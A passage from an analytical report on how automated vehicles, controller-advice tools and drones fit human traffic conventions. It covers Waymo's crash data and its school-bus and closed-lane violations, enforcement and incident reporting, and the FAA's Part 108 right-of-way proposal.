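- optimised advice, from a program that tried to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour and ignored what controllers preferred.

Conformance did not always raise acceptance, since personal advice did not rank first everywhere. The table gives the results for the two traffic scenarios in each country, along with the target distance between passing aircraft under the optimised advice. The required minimum is 5 nautical miles.

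| Country and scenario | Passing distance in optimised advice | Advice that controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised |
| Italy, B | 7.7 nautical miles | No overall difference |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised, ahead of group |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group, ahead of optimised |

The passing distance is probably part of the explanation. Controllers differ in how much room they like to leave, and they could adjust the suggested heading before accepting it. In Italian scenario A, they changed the passing distance by an average of only 0.54 nautical miles when the advice was optimised and 1.62 when it was personal. In Swedish scenario B, many thought the optimised advice left too much room. Controllers whose usual margin was close to the optimised one generally responded better than those whose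 margin was further away.

Distance can't be the whole explanation, because Swedish controllers liked the optimised advice in scenario A, where it left just as much room. The advice also differed in timing. It arrived about 20 seconds into the Italian scenarios but more than a minute and a half into the Swedish ones, and the experiment could not separate the two effects.

The personal advice was also less personal than its name implies. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so they based the advice on patterns in six solutions to the same conflict. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. In Italian scenario A, controllers even rated the optimised advice as closer to their own preference than the personal advice. MAHALO therefore doesn't overturn the MUFASA result, which used real solutions, but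 it shows that building a product on that result would be hard.

The researchers had also expected explanations to raise acceptance. Some suggestions appeared as a simple line, others came with a diagram of the headings that other aircraft blocked, and the fullest version added text that included the intended passing distance. More explanation did not raise acceptance overall, and in some cases acceptance fell, probably because seeing the intended distance let controllers recognize that they disagreed with it. This result is good for a safety authority, because an explanation that raised acceptance of every suggestion would be useless for spotting the bad ones.

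### Motion that people can read

Unlike a controller, who sees a suggestion before anything happens, a pedestrian has to work out from a car's movement what it is about to do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that designers often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it from the motion. The paper models both by assuming that people expect efficient movement, and its experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

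Consider a car travelling at 10 m/s, 50 m from a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting. The car is going to stop, and it can do so in two ways:

- It can hold its speed for 2.5 seconds and then brake at 2 m/s², which takes 7.5 seconds in all.
- It can brake at once at 1 m/s², which takes 10 seconds.

Anyone who knows the car will stop would probably expect the first method, because it is quicker. But with that method, the pedestrian can't tell for 2.5 seconds whether the car will stop or drive straight through. With the second method, the car has already lost a quarter of its speed by then.

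Suppose, for illustration, that half of all cars stop at this crossing. Of those that stop, 70% brake late and 30% brake early. Of those that don't, 2% slow down early anyway. A pedestrian who sees a car slowing early can be 94% sure that it will stop (0.30 divided by 0.32). If the car holds its speed, the chance that it will stop is 42% (0.70 divided by 1.68). Late braking is therefore more predictable than early braking, because most cars that stop do it, but less legible, because it leaves the pedestrian unsure whether the car will stop.

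Designers can also exaggerate too much. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggerated movement helped people read a robot's intention only up to a point. Beyond that point, the motion confused observers, and they became less confident about what the robot was doing. A car that stopped 30 m short of a crossing would probably confuse people too, because they might think it had broken down or was letting someone out.

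Legible motion may help people accept a machine as well as understand it. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance when people worked physically alongside a robot, and increased their trust and comfort. These experiments did not involve traffic, where people have less time and face greater risks.

A conformance test can miss legibility, because both cars in the example yield and would pass. Under Britain's draft safety principles, though, a car should signal its intentions clearly. An assessor could measure this by pausing a recording at several points and asking viewers what the car will do next. The most useful result would be how many seconds before the crossing most viewers answered correctly.

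### Whether passengers want a car that drives like them

Designers have often assumed that passengers want a car to drive the way they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a route. In a later session, they rode as passengers in simulated cars with four driving styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recorded steering so that the students would not recognise their own driving.

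Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, one that left more room and took junctions more slowly. The difference was clear in only two of the four driving tasks. On each task, between 80% and 93% of the students preferred the style they believed was theirs, but between 46% and 67% had failed to identify their own style. One student complained that a car replaying their own driving "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

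The sample was small and mostly under 25, and the simulator was a classroom screen that gave no sense of motion. But the result is consistent with that of the controllers, who also rejected some of their own decisions. Records of what people do therefore don't reliably predict what they will accept from a machine.

This weakens the case for copying ordinary drivers and supports using a careful driver as the model. If passengers prefer a car that drives more cautiously than they do, manufacturers have a commercial reason to build one. Drivers behind it, who were not asked, may feel differently.

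### What the British public expects

The British government commissioned research on public views of the careful and competent benchmark. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately, heard from an expert, and discussed crash statistics and traffic scenarios.

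The share of participants who thought the benchmark was a reasonable way to judge automated vehicles rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. Much of the increase seems to have come from people who had been unsure, since the share who were unsure fell from 44.8% to 16.7%.

A graph that placed the careful and competent driver well above the average one helped persuade participants to endorse the benchmark. Many had not understood "careful and competent" that way, and some thought half of all drivers already met the standard. Others wanted automated vehicles to match the top 5%. The participants therefore endorsed a demanding version of the benchmark, and regulators could not count on the same support if they approved a vehicle that only matched an ordinary licensed driver.

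Participants described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and being considerate, and rarely in terms of crash rates. They disagreed about how strictly a car should follow the rules. Non-drivers in Norfolk wanted it to follow the Highway Code very closely, but some drivers there worried that rigid rule-following would frustrate other motorists and provoke them into driving unsafely. The drivers were concerned about predictability, while the non-drivers probably had more reason to think about their own safety, since many non-drivers in the workshops saw current driving as dangerous.

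Participants trusted independent assessment more than they trusted the companies. When the researchers asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audit, 16 chose real-world safety results and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. One non-driver in Stirling would trust government approval without looking for any data. Certification alone can evidently lead people to accept a system, and because many people will never check the evidence behind it, the quality of that evidence matters more.

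A larger survey suggests that matching a careful driver would not satisfy most people. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people by DG Cities, a consultancy that also helped run the workshops.

| Safety of the vehicle, compared with a careful and competent driver | Willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
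| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

These answers are to a hypothetical question, which assumes that people know how safe the vehicle is. In reality they would have to rely on someone else's assurance. In a second survey, in February 2025, support for introducing automated vehicles widely almost doubled if they would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10%, compared with no change. But early fleets will be too small to confirm such a reduction, so the public would have to decide before that evidence existed. Many drivers seem content to wait. In a Thatcham Research survey cited in Insurance Times' *If safety is the promise of automated vehicles* (2026), 58% planned to let the technology mature before buying an automated car.

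The DG Cities survey also found that 92% of people underestimated how many are killed or seriously injured on British roads. The average guess was 11,402, and the official figure for 2023 was 29,711. Suraci argues that correcting this misconception could increase support for automated vehicles. It probably would, and people ought to know the true figure. But people who learn that human drivers are dangerous still don't know whether a particular automated car is any safer, so their support would increase without better grounds for trust.

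### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

Predictability also has a drawback, because people can exploit a machine whose behaviour they can foresee. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to model a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and the worst result comes if neither does. A pedestrian normally hesitates because a human driver might be distracted or unwilling to stop. An automated car will be cautious, so the pedestrian can step out with little fear. Charles Fox's case for a credible threat rests on the same reasoning.

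Suppose a pedestrian assigns a value of 1 to crossing immediately and −10,000 to being hit. She gains by stepping out if the chance of being hit is below 1 in 10,000. If human drivers fail to stop 1 time in 1,000, she waits. Automated cars that fail 1 time in 100,000 are safe enough that she steps out, whether or not she has the right of way.

The delays could add up. A car takes 60 seconds to drive 500 m at 30 km/h. If four pedestrians step out and each delays it by 10 seconds, the trip takes 100 seconds and the average speed falls to 18 km/h. Millard-Ball thought such delays could slow the adoption of automated cars in cities, but could also encourage neighbourhoods designed more for walking. Whether the delay counts as a failure therefore depends partly on whom the street is meant to serve.

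In mixed traffic, the effect depends on whether pedestrians can tell which cars are automated. If they can't, they have to act on the average risk. With the same figures, stepping out in front of a car then becomes worthwhile only when about 91% of cars are automated. If automated cars are visibly labelled, stepping out in front of them is worthwhile from the start. Some workshop participants wanted automated cars to be recognisable, which would help people predict them but also show pedestrians which cars they could safely step in front of.

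The calculation assumes that pedestrians know the risks and care only about time and injury. Many people also wait out of habit or courtesy, or because a child is watching. They may also worry that a human driver behind the automated car might not react when it brakes. For these reasons, the convention of waiting could last for some time after the danger that supported it has gone. If it doesn't, a city could put up barriers and fine pedestrians, or accept slower traffic on streets where many people walk.

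## Finding the gaps once robotaxis are in service

Simulators and surveys can only estimate how automated cars will get on with other road users. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, now provide direct evidence from American streets. Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers, but they have driven past stopped school buses, entered closed freeway lanes and blocked junctions. An authority that counted only crashes would have missed almost all of these failures, because so few ended in one.

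### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the 3.77 for human drivers. Over that distance, its cars had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had over 1,000. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction is 95%, or about 3 crashes instead of 58.

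Waymo makes the comparison as follows:

1. It counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires from operators of automated vehicles. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.
2. It calculates a human crash rate from police records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways.
3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city.
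4. It raises the human figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them never reach police records.

The last step matters less than one might expect. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but its researchers published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers had. Austin was the exception, with a higher rate than human drivers. In Waymo's own later figures, the injury crash rate in Austin was 84% below the human rate. The two studies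 counted different kinds of crash in different years, so both could be right.

The comparison has several gaps. It covers surface streets only, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare. It gives no separate result for deaths, for the same reason. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

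Waymo's benchmark is also the average driver, whereas the British and UN rules use a careful and competent driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. Still, a careful driver would have to crash less than a fifth as often as the average driver to match Waymo's figure.

### Crashes from behind

A car that stops completely at every stop sign and brakes early for pedestrians might surprise the driver behind. Waymo's injury-crash figures provide a rough test of whether this happens often enough to matter.

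| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction of any type that Waymo lists, and they make up nearly half of its injury crashes. The figures don't separate crashes in which the Waymo hit the car ahead from those in which another driver hit it from behind. But a two-car crash of this kind has one striking car and one struck car, so human drivers in Waymo's place should have been hit from behind in about 85 of the 169 crashes expected of them.

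If Waymo's cars never ran into the car ahead, all 88 crashes would involve someone hitting a Waymo, which is close to the 85 expected. If human drivers in fact report every injury crash, the adjustment for unreported crashes is wrong and the expected number falls to about 57. Other drivers would then be hitting Waymo's cars about 50% more often than they hit human-driven ones.

Cautious driving may therefore cause some extra collisions from behind, but these figures can't show that it does. Even on the least favourable assumption, there would be about 30 extra crashes, compared with about 260 fewer at junctions, where stopping and yielding matter most. Minor bumps are harder to judge because there is no good figure for human drivers to compare them with. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

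To find out whether caution contributes to crashes, an investigator would need to know what the car was doing in the seconds before each one. That would separate crashes in which a Waymo was behaving normally, such as waiting at a red light, from those in which it did something unusual, such as braking hard for a plastic bag.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is extended, and stay stopped until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. A careful driver waits because children may be crossing.

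Waymo's cars usually stopped or slowed too, but some then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software also had an instruction not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path.

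In the terms of the rulebooks that nuTonomy used, the software ranked two rules in the wrong order. To remedy this, Waymo gave staying stopped for the bus priority over clearing the way. Waymo had found the first case through its own monitoring on 22 September 2025, before police had issued any citations. It began installing the new software 44 days later and finished on 17 November. By then it had received 12 citations, though no car had hit anyone.

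The violations continued, and on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents took place after Waymo said it had updated every car. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026).

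Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. In autumn 2025 it received 12 in about seven weeks. At that rate, it would have received about 34 more in the 20 or so school weeks between April and early November. Something has probably improved, but a violation leads to a citation only if an officer or a camera records it.

### Closed freeway lanes

Drivers must stay out of lanes closed off with signs or cones. Most people do so even where the cones are far enough apart to drive between, because they understand that the cones represent a barrier and that workers may be behind it.

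In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that this happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause is a ranking error, like the one with school buses.

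Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips while it prepared an update. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway service resumed on 25 June.

The problem recurred in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three came after another software update on 6 November meant to keep the cars away from closed lanes, as Wilkins (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

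On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for automated vehicles, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban covers both passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo then withdrew its driverless cars from freeways in every other state where it used them.

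Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes Waymo calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is hard to accept, since its two recalls list 24 cases in eight months of cars entering closed lanes. None caused a collision or an injury. By the end of November, Waymo had no final remedy for its 4,488 cars other than keeping them off freeways. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

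### Dark traffic signals

In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across much of San Francisco. California drivers must treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, where everyone stops and then goes in order of arrival. When queues are long and nobody is sure who arrived first, people improvise. Hogan describes drivers nodding or waving to show whose turn it is (*Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*).

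During the power cut, Waymo's cars treated junctions with dark traffic lights as all-way stops, as designed. But they could also send requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waiting for a reply blocked junctions that were already congested. Waymo suspended its service during the outage. It then planned to give the cars information about outages so that they would cross dark junctions with less hesitation.

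Such a backlog can build quickly. Suppose 20 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If cars send 50 requests a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest must wait seven and a half minutes. On an ordinary day, with five requests a minute, nobody would notice a problem.

### Patrol cars and hand signals

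California's highway patrol sometimes slows all the traffic on a freeway so that crews can clear debris or a crash ahead. In this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes. Drivers have a general duty to obey police, but they can't tell from lane markings or speed limits what to do. Hogan, a motoring journalist, writes that his first traffic break confused him. He slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car anyway, because an officer swerving across the road with lights on clearly didn't want anyone to pass.

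On 6 November 2026, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass. It briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. The DMV cited the incident when it barred the company from freeways.

Officers who direct traffic by hand present a similar problem. Their instructions override the signals, and a human driver who has been told to wait keeps waiting if a lorry passes between her and the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision that happened after a Waymo obeyed an officer and then temporarily lost sight of the officer. Waymo updated its software by 6 November and filed a recall two weeks later.

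Robotaxis have also got in the way of emergency crews. The Verge (2026) reported that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Drivers must make way for an ambulance, and most will mount a kerb or reverse if they have to, which a car that stops whenever it is unsure can't do.

### Which failures count against conformance

The school bus and closed lane cases reflect badly on Waymo's system but do little to discredit conformance as a standard. The law was clear, other drivers expected the cars to follow it, and an assessor could check whether they had. Checking conformance was more useful here than crash statistics because it revealed dozens of dangerous acts that had not yet hurt anyone.

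Waymo's failure with school buses shows that testing each rule separately is not enough. Its software included the rule and might have passed a test with one bus on an empty road, but it failed when a second rule conflicted with the first. Censi and colleagues estimate that a complete rulebook would have about 200 rules, which can form about 19,900 pairs. Nobody could stage that many conflicts on a test track, but a manufacturer could simulate them.

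Car makers should also have to repeat the tests after any material change, as European trading firms do. The school bus fault appeared only after the August 2025 update, so approval tests of the earlier software could not have found it.

The narrowest conformance test, which checks only whether a car does something forbidden, would miss the failure in the power cut, because a car that waits ten minutes at a dark signal has not run it. The remedy is to require the car to go when its turn comes, as Fisher and colleagues' example of the grounded aircraft suggests. An assessor could set a time limit, say 10 seconds after the junction clears. But a test of one car would still miss the backlog, which arose because hundreds of cars relied on the same staff. The authority would have to test the whole operation under load, much as European trading firms must test their systems at twice the peak load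 of the previous six months.

Traffic breaks and hand signals are the hardest cases for conformance. The rule "obey the police officer" is short, but it depends on a lot of unwritten knowledge about who counts as an officer, what a gesture means, and how long an instruction lasts. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. The law relies on drivers being able to work this out, so an assessor learns very little by checking conformance to its text.

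Authorities can turn some of this knowledge into rules, for instance by forbidding automated cars to pass a patrol car that is weaving across lanes with its lights on. Hogan expects the cars to improve in this way "recall by recall". He may be right about common situations, but each new rule would come only after a car had made a mistake in traffic.

### Enforcement without a driver

California police can ticket a human driver for illegally passing a school bus, but until recently they had nobody to ticket when a driverless car did it. State law AB 1777 and rules that the DMV adopted in 2026 now let them issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must also answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, and emergency officials can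 declare an area off limits to automated vehicles. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that a fleet then has two minutes to leave or avoid the area.

These powers should help at a large fire, where crews can close off several streets before more cars arrive. They would have done little for the ambulance in Austin, because two minutes is about as long as it had to wait. A crew in that position needs a way to move the car immediately.

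A ticket is also a weak deterrent for a company. Fines of $500 for each of the 12 school bus citations would have totaled $6,000, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Notices are more useful as information, because a violation by one car is evidence about every car running the same software.

The authority should compare the number of notices with the size of the fleet. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars broke a traffic law only once in ten years, the company would commit more than one violation a day. A raw count would make this look alarming, even though few human drivers could match a rate of one violation in ten years.

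The strongest sanctions have come through permits. Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly. The DMV barred Waymo only from the roads where its cars had failed and let them continue elsewhere. It based that decision on repeated entries into construction zones and did not need to wait for a certain number of notices.

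Federal recalls work differently for robotaxis than for privately owned cars. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can update it within days, so it had already installed the school bus remedy when it filed the recall. The filing is still useful because it makes the company explain publicly what went wrong and when it knew. But the process lacks a prompt check that the remedy worked. NHTSA opened its inquiry almost a year after Waymo finished the update.

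### What to record besides crashes

Crashes are too rare to reveal most of these faults. Suppose a car that passes a stopped school bus hits a child once in 10,000 times. The 25 violations that schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded would have had about a 0.25% chance of injuring a child. An authority relying on crash data could have waited decades to discover the fault, or learned of it from a child's death.

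The federal reporting order covers crashes, and The Verge points out that blocked junctions and delayed emergency vehicles rarely appear in the data. The UN rules require broader reporting once vehicles are in service. Monitoring all the failures described here would require at least four kinds of records.

| Event | What to record | How to express it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Injuries, speeds, which vehicle struck the other, braking beforehand | Per million miles |
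| Near miss | Shortest time to collision, hardest braking by anyone involved | Per million miles |
| Infraction | The rule, any conflicting rule, any justification | Per encounter with that rule |
| Stoppage | Duration, vehicles held up, any emergency vehicle delayed | Minutes of delay per 1,000 trips |

Infractions need a different measure, violations per occasion on which the rule applies, because some rules rarely apply. Twenty-five violations would be a terrible record if the cars had met 500 stopped school buses, and a much better one if they had met 500,000. Dividing by miles would hide the difference, since most miles involve no school bus. Maierhofer and colleagues' stop-sign figures had a similar weakness.

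The authority should set the thresholds for near misses and stoppages. If companies set their own, one could report every firm press of the brake and another only the narrowest escapes, and the more open company would look worse. The same thresholds should apply to human drivers where possible. Cameras at a junction could record both robotaxis and human drivers, which would show whether robotaxis have more near misses than the human drivers around them.

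The record should also list justified departures from a rule. A car that crosses a solid line to avoid a child has done the right thing, and counting this as an ordinary infraction would give its maker a reason to program the car to stay in its lane even then. If many cars cross the same line at the same place, the road markings may be at fault.

Companies will usually hold the best data, and Waymo's monitoring found the first school bus case before the police did. But a car can't report a mistake that its software doesn't detect. If it fails to identify a construction zone, it will record an ordinary trip along an open lane. The authority therefore also needs outside evidence, including school bus camera footage and reports from road crews, firefighters and other drivers, and someone has to compare it with the cars' logs.

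## Changing the convention when the machine cannot follow it

Waymo's remedies changed its cars rather than traffic law, which makes sense when a machine can follow the rule. But drones flying miles from their operators can't always follow the rule that they must give way to every other aircraft, because they can't detect all of them. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a set of rules called Part 108, which would address this partly by changing who has to give way.

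### What the FAA proposed

Operators must now keep small drones in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. Part 108 would make flights beyond the operator's sight routine for drones of up to 1,320 lb, mostly below 400 ft. According to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a later notice that summarises the proposal, these drones would have presumptive right-of-way over crewed aircraft. A crewed aircraft would keep its priority only if it was:

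- broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out, the standard radio system for this purpose, or an approved alternative;
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
- in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busy airports; or
- over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated kind.

A separate provision covers "shielded areas", mainly the space within 50 ft of power lines, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines. A drone flying there with the infrastructure owner's permission would not have to yield to anyone.

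The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out on all crewed aircraft below 500 ft. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* quotes the agency's conclusion that this "was not tenable due to the additional cost and burden". The FAA instead planned to write requirements for a cheap portable transmitter that pilots could use solely to keep priority over drones. Broadcasting would remain voluntary, but pilots who didn't broadcast would lose right-of-way in much of the airspace near the ground.

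The exceptions follow the FAA's estimate of risk. In its formal comments, AOPA (2025) quotes the agency's explanation that low-flying crewed aircraft near airports are most concentrated in Class B and C airspace. Drones in that airspace would also have to detect aircraft that were not broadcasting. The FAA assumed that crewed aircraft would normally stay more than 50 ft from power lines.

Much of the plan came from an advisory committee's recommendations in the FAA's *UAS BVLOS ARC Final Report* (2022). The committee argued that a small, temporary risk of collisions was worth accepting because drones would eventually take over dangerous low-altitude work from human pilots.

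### A drone and a crop duster

Suppose a crop duster without a transmitter is flying at 125 knots (211 ft/s) over open farmland, and a small drone is ahead of it at the same height.

Under the current rule, the drone must yield. If its operator is watching and notices the crop duster a mile away, the operator has 25 seconds before it arrives. Even if the operator takes 10 seconds to respond, the drone can then move sideways at 30 ft/s and be 450 ft clear.

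The current rule works less well when the drone is out of its operator's sight. By December 2025, the FAA had granted over 1,000 waivers for such flights. Most relied on receivers that pick up ADS-B broadcasts, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. A drone with only a receiver would have to yield to the crop duster but could not detect it.

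Under the proposed rule, the crop duster must yield, so its pilot has to see the drone. To have 12.5 seconds to react at the crop duster's speed, the pilot must spot the drone from half a mile away. At that distance, a drone 3 ft across looks about as big as a pea 23 ft away. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) cites a modelling study from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. In the model, a pilot flying at this speed has less than a 10% chance of detecting a large drone in time, and almost no chance of detecting a small one.

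The drone would not have to detect the crop duster. The association, which represents crop-dusting businesses, also says the proposal would exempt Part 108 drones from the general duty to see and avoid other aircraft. In this encounter, the drone and the crop duster's pilot would probably not detect each other.

If the pilot installs a transmitter, the drone has to yield again. One drone operator told the GAO that its drones detect broadcasting aircraft a few miles away, and 3 miles would give the drone 75 seconds to yield. But hills and buildings can block the signal at low altitude, and the agricultural association notes that a portable transmitter's signal is much weaker directly ahead of the aircraft.

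A transmitter might not help a crewed aircraft near a power line. One proposed section excuses a drone in such a shielded area from yielding, while another leaves priority with any crewed aircraft that is broadcasting. Together they seem to give both aircraft priority, which fails Narkawicz and colleagues' test for a safe set of rules. AOPA reads the FAA's accompanying explanation as giving the drone priority.

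| Situation | Who must yield | Who must detect the other in order to yield | Who pays for equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | Drone | Drone operator, by eye or with sensors | Drone operator |
| Proposed rule, crop duster silent | Crop duster | Pilot, by eye | Neither has to buy anything for this encounter |
| Proposed rule, crop duster broadcasting | Drone | Drone operator, with a receiver | Pilot buys a transmitter, drone operator a receiver |
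| Proposed rule, crop duster broadcasting near a power line | Unclear | Unclear | Pilot, for uncertain benefit |

A pilot who spots fewer than one drone in ten can't yield anywhere near 98% of the time, the compliance rate that made it worthwhile to take priority at the road crossing. The proposal would give the drone a legal priority it could not safely rely on, and most of the time low air traffic would be the only thing preventing a collision.

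### Pilots' objections

It therefore matters how many aircraft fly near the ground, but the committee had poor data on this. Air traffic radar works badly below 500 ft, and only about 10% of crop dusters had ADS-B Out when researchers collected the low-altitude data. The data largely missed the aircraft that drones would have most trouble detecting, yet they were used as evidence that such aircraft were rare.

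The agricultural association estimates that crop dusters fly 24.4 million miles a year over American cropland at an average height of 38 ft. An FAA-sponsored study found that they regularly pass within 25 ft of power lines. *Part 108*, from the helicopter trade group VAI, reports that a small sample of the group's members flew more than 25,000 hours a year within 50 ft of structures.

Pilots' groups also object to the new basis for priority. The existing rules generally give priority to the less manoeuvrable aircraft. AOPA points out that many drones can stop, hover or change direction abruptly, while a loaded crop duster climbing over a power line has almost no room to turn. If its pilot suddenly saw a drone just above the line, the pilot might have to choose between hitting the drone, hitting the ground and stalling.

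Some pilots could not easily solve the problem by buying equipment. At least 17,000 American aircraft have no electrical system and can't run standard ADS-B Out equipment. Ambrose reports in *Rulemaking Watch* that balloonists and paraglider pilots told the FAA they often can't carry a transmitter and can't dodge a drone at short notice either.

The proposed rules would also be hard to apply in flight. A pilot can't see where a Category 5 area begins, and AOPA notes that priority could change as an aircraft crossed the boundary. The proposal doesn't define when a departure ends or an arrival begins. Two pilots who had read the rule carefully could disagree about who should give way, which a convention is meant to prevent.

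These groups have an interest in avoiding new costs, but their central safety argument is sound. Still, the current rule, which already requires drones to yield, does not guarantee safety. In 2024, pilots of agricultural aircraft reported five near misses or conflicts with drones to NASA's aviation safety reporting system, and one pilot hit the ground with a wingtip while taking evasive action.

### Drone operators' replies

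Many operators who want approval under Part 108 supported the change because it would reduce their need for expensive sensors. Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, opposed a general requirement to detect aircraft that are not broadcasting. It argued that the equipment would add weight and complexity but would not bring a matching safety benefit in every kind of operation. Another drone company told the GAO that heavier drones would do more damage in a collision.

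Among the available sensors, cameras can mistake birds for aircraft, microphones pick up wind and traffic, and ground radar covers only a fixed area. Yet Amazon's delivery business, Prime Air, wants every Part 108 drone to have detect-and-avoid equipment, partly because it also helps drones avoid birds, kites and other obstacles. Amazon's position makes it harder to argue that the equipment is impractical for the whole industry, although a small survey company may be less able to afford it.

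The trade groups also disagreed about right-of-way. The Small UAV Coalition wanted crewed aircraft below 500 ft to keep their right-of-way only if they broadcast. The Commercial Drone Alliance wanted to require all of them to broadcast and to have drones yield to those that did. The National Business Aviation Association also preferred putting transmitters on all aircraft to writing new right-of-way rules, according to DroneXL's *Business Aviation Group Pushes FAA for Universal Electronic Conspicuity* (2025).

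An earlier research report, ASSURE's *A54 Final Report* (2021), suggested keeping the two groups apart by letting aircraft without ADS-B reserve blocks of airspace. This could suit a crop duster that works one field for an hour, but would suit a glider pilot less well because the glider's route depends on the wind.

### The reopened comments

The FAA received approximately 3,100 comments, and more than half discussed right-of-way. In January 2026, it reopened the comment period for 14 days and asked seven questions. In brief:

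1. Do suitable alternatives to ADS-B Out exist now, and can they warn a user when they fail?
2. Do they have the same approved uses as ADS-B Out, and do they offer other benefits, such as anonymity?
3. How soon could they reach the market once a standard existed?
4. Should they meet the same performance requirements as ADS-B Out?
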